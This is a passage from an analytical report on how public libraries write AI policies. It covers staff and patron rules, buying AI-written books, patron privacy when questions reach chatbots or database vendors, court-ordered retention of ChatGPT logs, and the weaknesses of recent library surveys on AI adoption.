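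The group had planned to write a policy for patrons but decided that the internal work had to come first, according to Flores, a marketing manager at Bibliotheca. Members took what suited them from other libraries' policies, including Toronto's, and Moffatt called the result a patchwork. The policy applies to staff and volunteers. The library's chief executive, rather than its board, approved it, which makes it easier to change. All staff then took a course in digital media literacy.

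This flexibility makes the policy harder for the public to find. *Whitby Library Policies*, the list on Whitby Public Library's website, includes no AI policy. The webinar's audience got a link to the policy, but a patron who checked only the list would not know it existed.

Library boards vote on AI policies in public, but residents might not take part. In Arlington Heights, no member of the public commented when the committee discussed the AI policy or when the board adopted it. Arlington Heights Memorial Library's *Minutes of the Regular Meeting of the Board of Library Trustees* (2026) show that all seven trustees voted in favor.

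Lower Merion involved its board from the start. Three board members joined the library director, the reference librarian and Adam Haigh, the technology librarian, in a working group that met about eight times between September 2025 and April 2026. The group reviewed each existing policy and added a sentence or paragraph where AI was relevant. For example, staff may not use AI to change the original intent or context of promotional photographs, and the security camera rules now prohibit facial recognition.

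The group also produced a new reference policy, which took effect in April. Under it, staff make "reasonable efforts" not to use AI to research a patron's question. If they do use it, they tell the patron and offer to verify the answer. Oscar Grady, by contrast, allows staff to use AI for reference if they check the answer and disclose the tool.

Lower Merion puts each AI rule where the person who needs it will look, so a librarian choosing books finds the relevant rule in the selection policy. But a new employee has to read several documents to learn all the rules, and a survey of which libraries have an AI policy could record Lower Merion as having none.

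### Whether to buy books written by AI

The Lower Merion group revised its selection policy the most. According to Flores, the first version ruled out anything that AI had written, generated or narrated. The group relaxed the ban when it considered enforcement, since AI material is getting harder to recognize and vendors may not disclose it. The library now makes reasonable efforts not to buy such material. If it deliberately adds an AI item or finds one on its shelves, it labels the item in the catalogue.

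Libraries disagree about whether to exclude works made by AI. Boise Public Library's *The Nature and Quality of Materials* excludes works created primarily by AI "without clear human involvement," on the grounds that they lack coherence, accuracy and quality. In Ohio, Medina County District Library's *Collection Materials and Selection* permits works made partly or wholly by AI. Salt Lake County's library in Utah decides case by case, and its staff told WebJunction that they would consider an AI-narrated audiobook if no human-narrated version existed and the content met their usual criteria.

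Boise's reasons fit ALA's idea of selection because they concern the book's quality. They are also general claims about AI writing and will become less reliable as the models improve. A librarian can already reject an incoherent book under the ordinary criteria, so the extra rule matters only when an AI-written book is good.

Brookfield gives a broader set of reasons for its "zero-AI philosophy": factual errors, its support for human artistry, and the claim that AI-created titles cannot be copyrighted. Supporting human authors is a legitimate aim for a library, but a patron who wanted a sound AI-written guide to obscure software might fairly ask why the library would not buy it.

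Salt Lake County's approach seems the best of these because the library considers what the patron would get instead. There may be no alternative to an audiobook with no human narrator.

### How often to review the rules

Only one of the seven policies in the table, Onondaga County Public Library's, has a specific review date. The library's board approved the policy on March 18, 2026, and set the review for March 2031. The February 23 draft had ended with a promise of annual review, which the approved text leaves out.

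Five years is a long time between reviews of an AI policy. A policy approved in March 2021 on the same schedule would first have been due for review in March 2026, more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The long interval is defensible, partly because the central rule, that staff must not give patrons' data to unauthorized tools, does not depend on which chatbots exist. Details of approved tools belong in separate administrative procedures. A staff group, the AI Community of Practice, provides training and will send updates as courts decide copyright cases. The board can presumably also reopen the policy early.

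The definitions and prohibitions in Onondaga's policy mostly concern what an employee shares with an AI tool. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, can open files and read email without anyone typing the contents into a chatbot. Onondaga's policy does not define agentic AI, though Waterloo Public Library's *Acceptable AI Use Policy*, from Ontario, does. A careful reader might decide that giving an agent access to a mailbox counts as sharing data, but employees should not have to work that out for themselves.

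St. Catharines Public Library (2025), also in Ontario, scheduled its first review after one year, and Haigh suggested in the webinar that every six months might be better. Two reviews a year would be a lot for a library with four staff, but it could manage a yearly check of the definitions and the list of tools, with a board vote only if something needs to change. That would catch most problems well before 2031.

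### Why few rules bind patrons

Of 17 libraries with a separate AI policy, 15 have policies that cover only staff and others who act on the library's behalf, such as volunteers, trustees and contractors. These include Seattle Public Library's *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from a big-city system, and Naples Library's *AI (Artificial Intelligence) Policy* (2025), from a village library in upstate New York. The 17 libraries are not a random sample, but the imbalance is large enough that it probably holds more widely.

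The exceptions are Emma S. Clark and Provo, Utah. Provo City Library's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* mostly warns patrons that AI can be wrong and that the library cannot guarantee their privacy. It also refers them to the existing computer rules and commits the library to regularly clearing data from public AI stations. Lower Merion includes a similar warning in the terms patrons accept each time they log in to a public computer.

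Emma S. Clark goes further, prohibiting patrons who use the library's AI tools from entering other people's personal information or generating "illegal, harmful, harassing, or inappropriate content." The ban on illegal content adds little to the law, but "inappropriate" could cover a murder scene in a patron's novel. OWWL's *Policy Library*, from a library system elsewhere in New York, advises that a valid policy needs specific and measurable language, and "inappropriate" probably doesn't meet that standard.

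Libraries rarely explain why their AI policies leave patrons out, but several reasons are plausible. Existing rules already cover most misconduct. In Toronto and Vaughan, codes of conduct and internet policies apply to patrons' use of AI on library equipment, so harassing someone with an AI-made image breaks the same rule as harassing them with a photograph. To enforce AI rules for patrons, staff would also have to read patrons' prompts, which conflicts with patron confidentiality. And a library has authority over its employees' work that it does not have over an adult's reading or writing. In the United States, a public library that banned adults from using a lawful chatbot might face the kind of lawsuit that Loudoun County's library board lost over internet filters.

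More libraries may write rules for patrons. ALA (2026) has published a guide to AI policies by Robin Hastings, a library consultant in Kansas, with separate chapters on staff and public-facing policies.

School districts have been much more willing than libraries to restrict AI use by the people they serve. In September 2026, the two largest US districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, September 2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

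Schools and public libraries have different duties and audiences. The law requires children to attend school, where teachers supervise them, decide how they should learn and assess whether they have learned. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay defeats the purpose of the assignment. Public libraries serve people of all ages who come by choice, and they do not set or grade assignments. Librarians generally let parents decide what a child may read or use, although federal law requires some libraries to filter certain images.

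A New York seventh grader who is not allowed to use a chatbot at school can use one at a public library the same afternoon, because the school district's ban does not apply to the library. A librarian who helps the student has no duty to enforce the school's rule, but can ask what the assignment allows as part of an ordinary reference interview.

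## Patron privacy when a chatbot is involved

Nearly every library AI policy forbids staff from entering patrons' data into a chatbot. The ban extends a much older duty to protect privacy, which the ALA Code of Ethics applies to "information sought or received" as well as to what people borrow. Without that protection, some people would never ask a librarian about a divorce or a frightening diagnosis.

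### What the law protects

New York law protects library records that contain names or other identifying details about users. It covers public, school, college and university libraries, library systems, and free association libraries (private nonprofits that serve the public). New York State Courts' *Library records* gives the full text of the statute, with a legal commentator's remark that people's reading habits are "nobody's business but their own." The statute's open-ended list of examples includes loans, photocopy requests, database searches and reference queries, so a chatbot log could qualify. A library may disclose these records if disclosure is necessary for its proper operation, if the user asks or consents, or if a subpoena, court order or other statute requires it.

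*Government Code section 7927.105* bars any California library that receives public funding from disclosing "patron use records," which include the details people give to get a library card and any record that identifies what a patron borrowed, searched for or asked. The rule, which was *Section 6267* (2021) before California renumbered its public-records law, also binds a "private actor" that stores the records for a public agency. Library staff may see the records in the course of their duties, but anyone else needs the patron's written permission or a superior court order.

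The difference that matters for chatbots is that California's law mentions private companies, so it could bind a database vendor, while New York's does not specify who must keep the records confidential. The two states' rules on legal demands are more similar than they appear, because in New York a subpoena for a library's records normally has to come from a judge. Both laws protect only records that identify someone, so they probably don't cover a question that gives no clue to who asked it.

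In Ireland, the main protection comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which covers all personal data. Organizations may process health information, a special category under the law, only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. An Irish library that had a chatbot company process patrons' questions on its behalf would need a contract requiring the company to follow the library's instructions. The GDPR also binds the company directly, for example on data security. Patrons can ask the library to erase their data, with some exceptions, and the company must help the library do so. US library statutes mostly lack comparable protections.

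### Four ways to ask about a diagnosis

Suppose a patron has just learned that they may have Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, and wants to know what to expect. The question is sensitive for the whole family, because each child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The question could reach an AI model in four ways. The first two rows of the table use ChatGPT as an example.

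| Route | Who holds the text | For how long | Use in training | Who could demand it | Does a library statute apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patron's own account on a library computer | OpenAI; the library may have browser or network logs | Until the patron deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | Yes, unless the patron opts out | Police with a warrant; parties to a lawsuit, through a court | To the library's logs, but probably not to OpenAI's copy |
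| Librarian's consumer account | OpenAI | Until the librarian deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | Yes, unless the librarian opts out | The same, and perhaps anyone who files a public-records request | Yes, if the question identifies the patron |
| AI feature in a licensed database | The vendor, and often a separate model company | Depends on the vendor's contract | Depends on the contract | Police or litigants, from either company | Probably in California; less clear in New York |
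| Model on the library's own machine | The library | As long as the library chooses | Only if the library does it | Police or litigants, from the library | Yes, if the record identifies the patron |

#### The patron's own account

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company can keep a deleted chat beyond 30 days for security or legal reasons, or if it has already stripped the chat of identifying details and separated it from the account. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company may use personal data, including prompts, to personalize ads for people on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers, but a limited number of its employees and contractors may read them, for example to investigate abuse. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used." A patron asking about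 their own Huntington's disease would be entering such information, and would do better to use a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on and normally deletes within 30 days.

Other companies handle deletion differently. Anthropic also removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years if the user has allowed training. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it may keep the text for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The five-year period dates from 2025, when Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to accept the new terms. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini* page. Under the terms Google (2025) published in March, it kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even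 if the user deleted them. Google's current terms (2026) still allow human review for safety when a user has turned off saved activity. Librarians who teach patrons to delete chats will have to check these terms regularly.

Police could obtain the chat without the librarian knowing. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant before it gives US police the content of chats, but only a subpoena for other account information. In an emergency, it may disclose data without either. It normally notifies the user first. The warrant requirement is, on paper, stricter than New York's library statute, which allows disclosure under a subpoena. But OpenAI's policy on police requests does not cover lawsuits between private parties, and its privacy policy also lets it share data on its own initiative if it decides that someone has broken its rules.

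Neither state's library statute is likely to cover OpenAI's copy of the chat, because OpenAI keeps it for its own purposes and not for the library. The statutes plausibly cover records the library holds, such as a computer booking or browsing log. In California, Monterey County Free Libraries' *Confidentiality of Patron Records Policy and Procedures* (2002, updated 2024) treats websites visited and reference questions as confidential. The library also needs to clear each browser session, or the next person at the computer may find the chat still open.

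#### A librarian's consumer account

If a patron asks a question at the desk and a librarian pastes it into ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms are the same, but the chat is in the librarian's account, where the patron cannot delete it or opt out of training. Even without a name, a prompt about a 41-year-old school bus driver whose father died of Huntington's could identify that person to anybody in a small town.

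New York's statute lists reference queries, so it plausibly covers a prompt like this. The librarian could argue that the disclosure was necessary for the library's proper operation, but that argument is weak if a medical encyclopedia or a less detailed prompt would have answered the question. Onondaga County Public Library's February draft treats sharing a patron's personal information with an AI model as a violation of confidentiality law.

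#### An AI feature in a database

When a patron uses an AI feature in a health database, both the database vendor and the company whose model it rents may store the patron's question. Model companies offer better privacy terms to business customers than to consumers. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. After 30 days, it normally deletes text sent through its API, the service other companies use to build on its models. Some customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store the text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* describes a similar 30-day limit for its API, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its rules.

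None of these terms covers the vendor's own copy. A vendor could have a zero-retention agreement with OpenAI and still keep every question on its own servers for years.

Many databases are open to anyone on the library's network, so the vendor sees only which library a patron's question came from. If the patron signs in with a card number or a personal account, the vendor can link the question to that person. In California, the vendor would then probably count as a private actor storing records for the library. The vendor might argue that it keeps the logs for its own purposes, so the contract should state that it holds them on the library's behalf.

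#### A model on the library's machine

A model that runs on the library's own machine does not send the question to an outside company unless the software searches the web. The software may still save a chat history, and if the city's IT department manages the machine, city employees may be able to read it. Any saved text that identifies the patron is plausibly a library record in both states. Police or litigants would have to seek it from the library, which gives the director a chance to call a lawyer. If the library has turned off logging, it may have no chat history to hand over.

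### What to ask a database vendor

A library has the most to gain from asking questions when it is buying a database, because so much depends on the contract. ALA wants libraries to find out ten things:

| What to find out | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether AI features are on by default | Patrons' questions may already be going to a model that nobody at the library approved |
| Whether the library can disable them | The only way to refuse the AI may be to cancel the database |
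| What data the system collects | The vendor may store a card number or location with the question |
| Whether it logs prompts, searches, account activity, reference interactions or staff inputs | A written record may exist of a question that a librarian would never have written down |
| Whether data go into model training or product improvement | The vendor's employees may read questions even if no model trains on them |
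| Where the data are stored | Courts and police in another state or country may have power over them |
| Which subprocessors (outside companies that handle data for the vendor) are involved | A model company that the library has never dealt with may receive every question |
| How long data are retained | A subpoena or a data breach could reach back months or years |
| How data can be deleted | Backups or de-identified copies may survive |
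| What audit or exit rights the library has | The library may be unable to check the other nine answers, or to recover its data when it leaves |

A director with time for only a few of these could start by asking whether the library can switch the feature off, which other companies receive patrons' questions, and how long each one keeps the text. A promise to delete text after 30 days may apply to the model company but not to the vendor.

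A vendor's answers about patron privacy are only promises. Audit rights would let a library check whether the vendor keeps them. A library with four staff is not going to inspect a vendor's servers, but a state library or consortium might. A court order may also force even an honest vendor to break its promises.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems. Other news publishers later joined the litigation, and the publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 Wang had refused to make OpenAI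 preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when she issued the May order.

OpenAI started keeping deleted and temporary chats in mid-May but did not tell users until June 5, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The court order affected free and paid consumer accounts and most API customers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero-retention agreements. A patron who deleted a chat about Huntington's disease that May would have seen it disappear from the screen without being told that OpenAI still had it.

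District Judge Sidney Stein let the chat-preservation order stand in June 2025, Law360 reported. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26 under an agreement with the publishers, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In October, OpenAI said it would continue to store some data dating from April to September 2025, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

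The publishers also sought a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, which their outside lawyers and hired consultants would be able to see, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, and proposed searching for the relevant ones instead. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, finding that existing court orders and the removal of identifying details protected users well enough. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied.

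The dispute over the logs continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). By early November the court had still not decided whether training on the articles was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). ALA has joined a brief that supports fair use, which puts it on OpenAI's side on copyright, but ALA's own guidance would stop most librarians from giving OpenAI a patron's question.

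The case shows that a court can override a promise to delete chats, even in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the person who typed them. It does not show that a deleted chat became public. The 20 million chats came from before the preservation order, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not giving the preserved data to anyone at that time. The order did not affect customers whose text OpenAI never stored, which is a good reason for libraries to ask vendors for zero retention and not just quick deletion. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data to begin with.

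### When a prompt is a public record

Most public libraries are government bodies, and state laws give people a right to see government records. A prompt a librarian writes at work may be one of those records. Confidentiality is a reason to delete a patron's question or never write it down, but public-records law may require the library to keep it and release it on request.

Under the sample clauses in the PLA policy template on the ALA website, prompts follow the same retention rules as other library records. The library does not have to keep a prompt unless staff make it part of an official record or rely on it in making one. Anything the library keeps may be open to disclosure under the state's freedom of information law, subject to exemptions. The Onondaga draft left member libraries to decide how they would retain records of AI use.

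The exemptions should prevent most disclosures of patrons' questions. In California, Government Code section 7927.100 exempts circulation records that identify borrowers, and the broader rule on patron use records covers inquiries. New York's freedom of information law exempts records that another state statute makes confidential. But applying these exemptions takes time and can lead to mistakes. If a journalist requests every prompt that staff wrote in March, an employee must read them all and black out whatever could identify a patron. An employee who used a personal account would first have to search it for library business.

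Exempting all prompts from disclosure would be a mistake, because they can show how a public body uses AI, such as whether staff had a chatbot rank job applicants. It is better to keep information about patrons out of prompts. A library can then release a prompt that asks for a reading list on inherited diseases without harming anyone.

### Whether strict rules protect anyone

Patrons already tell chatbots a great deal. In November 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, including for "some of the most personal parts of their lives." The patron who may have Huntington's may well have already asked a chatbot about it. If so, a librarian who refuses to type the same question into the same chatbot does very little to protect the patron's privacy and may give a less useful answer.

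The objection has some force against rules that ignore what the patron wants. Onondaga's staff may not enter a patron's details even if the patron asks them to, although New York's statute allows disclosure with consent. The ban is easy to follow, and staff don't have to judge whether a patron understands the risk. But it means less help for people who cannot type well or read English easily, who are among those who most need a librarian.

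It is a much weaker argument for letting staff use patrons' data freely. A library's legal duty doesn't depend on what patrons do elsewhere, just as a doctor may not reveal a patient's illness because the patient has posted about it online. Some patrons also come to the desk because they don't want to tell a chatbot, and a librarian can't assume that a particular patron would be willing to. A patron who dislikes a company's terms can stop using its chatbot, but few people have a second public library to turn to. Libraries should therefore be strict about what their own staff and vendors do with patrons' questions, and leave adults free to use chatbots themselves once they know what happens to the text they enter.

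### Four possible remedies

Anonymizing prompts is the easiest remedy, and the PLA template requires it. It works best if the librarian rewrites the question instead of just removing the name. For example, "What are the early symptoms of Huntington's disease?" contains nothing about the patron. A librarian can rewrite one question in seconds, whereas OpenAI put the time needed to anonymize 20 million chats at about 12 weeks (The Decoder, *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, 2025). Rewriting fails when the answer depends on the details, as when a patron wants help understanding a specialist's letter. The librarian should then suggest a doctor or a medical reference book, or let the patron decide whether to use a chatbot.

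A shared library login hides patrons' identities from the AI company but can expose their questions to other patrons. The next patron may see earlier questions in the chat history, or get answers that draw on details saved from earlier chats. Temporary chats with personalization turned off would avoid most of this. The company still receives the time of each question and the library's internet address, which someone could match against the computer bookings to identify a patron. Some shared-access schemes might instead offer separate accounts under a library subscription. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, the administrators of a business account may be able to read its users' chats, so the library could gain access to questions it would never have recorded.

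ALA favors opt-in consent, which keeps an AI feature off until the patron chooses it. This fits the law in both states, though California requires written authorization before a library discloses records to an outsider. A useful notice would name the companies that receive the question and say how long they keep it. But a frightened person may click through any notice, and a patron who asks about a parent's illness cannot consent for the parent. Consent also does not stop a subpoena. Opt-in consent makes sense as a minimum for any optional AI feature, but the library still needs to check the vendor.

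Local models give the strongest protection, because the question need not leave the building. But a model small enough for an ordinary library computer is likely to make more mistakes than the largest commercial ones, and a wrong answer about Huntington's disease could do more harm than a stored question. Someone also has to install the model, update it and check that it isn't saving chats, which would be hard for a library with four staff. A consortium could run a model for many libraries, but it would then hold the questions and need the same rules on logging and access. For basic health questions, a library probably has little reason to go to this trouble, because MedlinePlus, a free website from the US National Library of Medicine, already explains Huntington's in plain language.

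## Surveys of library directors, staff and the public

Rules on patrons' data only work if someone at the library has thought about AI. But in March 2026, 54% of the small public library directors who answered a US survey said that their institution had never discussed AI in a structured way. The figure comes from OCLC Research's *What 698 library leaders are telling us about AI*, the most useful recent survey of American directors. OCLC is a nonprofit cooperative that runs a shared library catalogue and sells software and other services to libraries.

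### What directors told OCLC

OCLC emailed a survey to 5,670 directors of public and academic libraries between March 3 and 12, and 698 completed it. Of these, 24% used AI daily, 40% occasionally, and 36% infrequently or not at all. The answers appear to describe the directors' own habits, so they don't show how many libraries offer AI to patrons.

Among respondents, 13% were more excited than concerned about AI in their library, 33% were more concerned than excited, 39% felt both equally, and 15% were unsure. Only 7% said they gave clear direction and expectations for using AI in their organizations.

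The results differed widely by library size. At small public libraries, 14% of directors used AI daily and 26% didn't use it at all. In the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), whose members are large research libraries, mostly at universities, 67% of directors used it daily. When asked about structured discussions, 33% of directors at medium public libraries and 21% at large ones said AI had never come up, but no ARL director did. OCLC found that large public and academic libraries behaved more like each other than like small libraries of their own type. This suggests that staff and money affect a library's use of AI at least as much as whether it serves a town or a university.

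The figure of zero for ARL libraries that hadn't discussed AI may come from very few responses. OCLC does not say how many ARL directors answered, but its percentages for the group (67% using AI daily and 39% more excited than concerned) are consistent with as few as 18. If 18 randomly chosen directors had all discussed AI, the true share that hadn't could be as high as 15%. Libraries can also discuss AI without being prepared for it. ARL's *Tracking the AI Evolution in Research Libraries*, which reports on a January 2026 poll of its members, describes gaps in governance and uneven readiness among staff.

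Some of OCLC's more positive results deserve less weight. Most directors (87%) agreed that they actively consider ethical risks when making decisions about AI, but few people would deny this about themselves. And 72% agreed that their staff feel comfortable raising concerns, but the staff are better placed to say. OCLC also calls trust "the defining issue," although only 30% named privacy, bias or ethical risk as their top concern.

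### What a 12% response rate does to the figures

About 12% of the invited directors replied. OCLC reports response rates of 16% for public libraries and 9% for academic ones, which imply roughly 430 public and 270 academic replies. The rates also imply that OCLC invited about 2,700 public library directors, less than a third of the number of US public library systems. OCLC doesn't explain how it chose which directors to invite.

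OCLC gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. For 698 replies and a share near 50%, the usual formula at the 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 698), or 3.7 points. Because the replies came from a sizeable part of the 5,670 directors invited, statisticians would multiply this by √((5,670 − 698) ÷ 5,669), which lowers it to just under 3.5. OCLC probably rounded this corrected figure to a whole number. For the public library directors alone, the corrected margin is about 4.3 points.

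Neither version accounts for the bigger problem, which is that the directors chose whether to answer. A margin of error covers only chance differences in who is drawn for a random sample. The table shows how the 7% figure for directors who give clear direction would change under different assumptions about the 4,972 who didn't reply.

| Assumption about directors who did not reply | True share giving clear direction |
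|---|---|
| None of them give it | 1% |
| They are half as likely to give it | 4% |
| They are just like those who replied | 7% |
| They are twice as likely to give it | 13% |
| All of them give it | 89% |

Without any assumptions about the directors who didn't reply, the share of invited directors who give clear direction could be anywhere from 1% to 89%. The top of that range is hard to believe. For even half of the invited directors to give clear direction, 56% of those who didn't reply would have to do so, eight times the 7% rate among those who did. So most of the invited directors probably don't give clear direction, but 7% is not a precise figure for the whole group.

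PLA's fall 2025 survey gives some evidence of the direction of the error, because PLA could compare the libraries that replied with the federal census of all public libraries. According to Goek, city systems made up 11.4% of the replies but 6.0% of all systems, while systems serving fewer than 10,000 people made up 43.7% of the replies but 57.4% of all systems. The libraries that replied had an average of 0.15 bookmobiles each, almost twice the true figure of 0.08. After PLA weighted the replies to correct for size and other differences, the estimate fell to 0.09.

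OCLC's description of its method doesn't mention weighting. If larger public libraries were also more likely to answer OCLC's survey, its overall figures overstate how far along public libraries are with AI. Directors with no interest in AI may also have ignored the emailed invitation, which would push the figures in the same direction.

### Clarivate's survey

Clarivate's *Pulse of the Library 2026* is larger and global, but it contains less about public libraries. Clarivate sells databases and library software, including AI research assistants, and it advertises them on the same page as the survey results. Clarivate and the magazine Library Journal promoted the survey through email, mailing lists, website pop-ups and social media between April 22 and May 18, 2026. Clarivate analyzed 1,876 responses.

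The survey's response rate can't be calculated because the number of people who saw the invitation is unknown. Several people from one library could also answer, so percentages of respondents may differ from percentages of libraries. Academic libraries supplied 65% of the responses, leaving at most about 660 from public and national libraries together. Of the public library responses, 89% came from the United States.

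Among public libraries, 67% had no defined strategic position on AI, and 37% had no structured way of making decisions about it, compared with 28% of all respondents. The main attraction was staff productivity, which 60% of public libraries named as a top objective. Clarivate adds that some libraries have deliberately left their position undefined because they have ethical concerns or want to see the tools mature.

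Worldwide, only 3% of libraries were in active implementation of AI, while 33% were still exploring and evaluating it and 30% had no plans or were not actively pursuing it. Clarivate (2026) reports in its press release that 16% were in moderate or active implementation, and 28% in mainland China. Among academic libraries, 46% were at some stage of implementation. Given their share of the sample, the figure for public and national libraries can be no more than about 20%.

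Clarivate reports few gains in AI implementation, but changes in the sample make this hard to judge. Between 2025 and 2026, the academic share of respondents fell from 77% to 65%, and the US share rose from 46% to 57%. Academic libraries are further along in implementation than public ones, and Clarivate finds US libraries less likely to adopt AI. These shifts would make overall progress look slow even if individual libraries were implementing AI faster.

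Clarivate's commercial interest shows more in its interpretation than in its numbers. It calls the gap between fast-moving users and careful libraries the "central tension" of the research, a natural view for a company that sells AI to libraries. It also stresses that libraries with an AI strategy and a structured decision process report more progress. Clarivate says this is a correlation, and the progress could have led to the strategy, since a library that has bought an AI tool has good reason to write one. But a vendor has little to gain from finding that two-thirds of public libraries have no position on AI, and this result is consistent with OCLC's.

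### Surveys of library staff

Library staff report more use of AI than one would expect from Clarivate's figures. *How Librarians Are Using Generative AI* (Luo, 2025) reports a San José State University survey of 272 librarians from public, academic, law, medical, government and other libraries. Of these, 66.5% used generative AI at work. Text tools such as ChatGPT were the most popular, and 165 librarians used them to draft reports and presentations, make up teaching examples and get help with reference work.

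The librarians gave the tools an average of 6.76 out of 10 for effectiveness. Their most common complaints were unreliable answers, ethical and privacy concerns, and the difficulty of writing good prompts. Over half stressed the need for hands-on training. Among those who hadn't used generative AI, the most common reason was a lack of interest. Refusal on principle, which the profession is debating, may therefore account for only some of the people who don't use AI.

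Luo's summary has no separate figure for public librarians and no explanation of how the 272 respondents were recruited. Two-thirds is probably too high for library workers in general, since people who use a tool are more likely to answer questions about it. In Whitby's survey of its own staff, the share was only 30%. That survey covered a single library but wasn't aimed at librarians with something to report.

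Informal polls reach librarians with stronger views. WebJunction's *AI Poll Results* summarizes responses from 238 people, most of whom had significant reservations about AI in libraries. About 15% were strongly skeptical or opposed, and asked why libraries should use it at all.

In *Results From the Library 2.0 Survey on "AI Readiness"*, Hargadon (2025) reports sending a survey on libraries' readiness for AI to a mailing list of 80,000 librarians and other staff and receiving 384 replies, or 0.5%. A more general survey on libraries and AI that spring had drawn 3,690 replies. Hargadon had expected the drop, reasoning that only people who felt able to report on their library's position would answer. If so, a survey meant to measure readiness would mostly miss libraries where nobody had thought about AI.

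A University of Washington survey on AI policy in public libraries may have the same problem. The invitation, FitzGerald's *Help us understand AI policy in public libraries!* (2026), went out on several library mailing lists in March and asked for staff in the United States and Canada who were "familiar with their library's AI activities." Nobody at a library with no AI activities would fit that description. The results do not seem to have come out by early December 2026. They should be useful for learning what AI policies contain, but not for estimating how many libraries have one.

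### Why there is no good national figure

PLA runs the survey best placed to show what US public libraries do about AI, but none of the 18 questions in the latest edition mentions AI. In fall 2025, PLA invited every library system in the country to take part and got 1,896 replies, a response rate of 20.6%. It deliberately left most digital literacy services to its separate technology survey, although Goek does report on technology help for older adults. In written comments, 259 libraries described changes in their communities' digital needs, such as residents who lack the devices or skills to use online services.

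The Public Library Association (PLA) rotates its fall surveys among technology, staffing and community services, according to *PLA Surveys and Data*. It last covered technology in 2023 and planned to do so again in 2026. Because it normally publishes results the following summer, the next technology results should appear in mid-2027. Until then, the available figures come from samples that haven't been weighted to match the country's libraries. Small and rural systems, which are the majority, are the most likely to be underrepresented.

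### Where the library surveys agree and clash

| Survey | Who answered | Replies | Response rate | Main result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCLC Research, March 2026 | US public and academic library directors | 698 | 12% | 7% give clear direction |
| Clarivate, April–May 2026 | Library workers worldwide, mostly academic | 1,876 | Unknown | 67% of public libraries have no defined position |
| Luo, published November 2025 | US librarians of all types | 272 | Not stated | 66.5% use generative AI at work |
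| Goek, fall 2025 | US public library systems | 1,896 | 20.6% | No question on AI |

Surveys by OCLC and Clarivate both found that most public libraries lack a settled approach to AI. The surveys used different questions and found respondents in different ways, which makes this shared result more believable than if it came from either survey alone. Both also found that the main attraction of AI was saving staff time, and that worries about privacy and bias were common.

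The survey results differ most clearly on how much libraries use AI. Almost two-thirds of the directors in OCLC's survey used it at least occasionally, as did two-thirds of the librarians in Luo's, yet only 16% of Clarivate's respondents reported moderate or active implementation. The figures differ mostly because OCLC and Luo asked about a person's own use, while Clarivate asked about the institution's. A librarian who drafts a flyer with a free chatbot counts as a user in Luo's survey, even if the library has implemented nothing.

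Staff at many libraries are therefore probably using AI before the library has told them what is allowed. The surveys can't show how many, because none collected answers about both AI use and library rules from the same people.

OCLC's 7% and Clarivate's 67% can also be consistent. Clarivate's figure suggests that up to a third of public libraries have a position, but a library can have a position without giving its staff clear direction. For example, a director may have decided to wait for better tools without telling reference staff whether they can use ChatGPT.

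Opinions about AI also vary with the question asked. Clarivate's *Pulse of the Library* (2025) reports survey responses from more than 2,000 librarians in 109 countries and regions. Only 7% of US respondents were optimistic about AI's benefits. Library Learning Space reported that the figure was between 27% and 31% in Asia and some other regions. Luo's more favorable average of 6.76 out of 10 measures whether the tools are effective, and a librarian can find a chatbot useful for writing and still expect it to do harm.

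### How far the public trusts libraries

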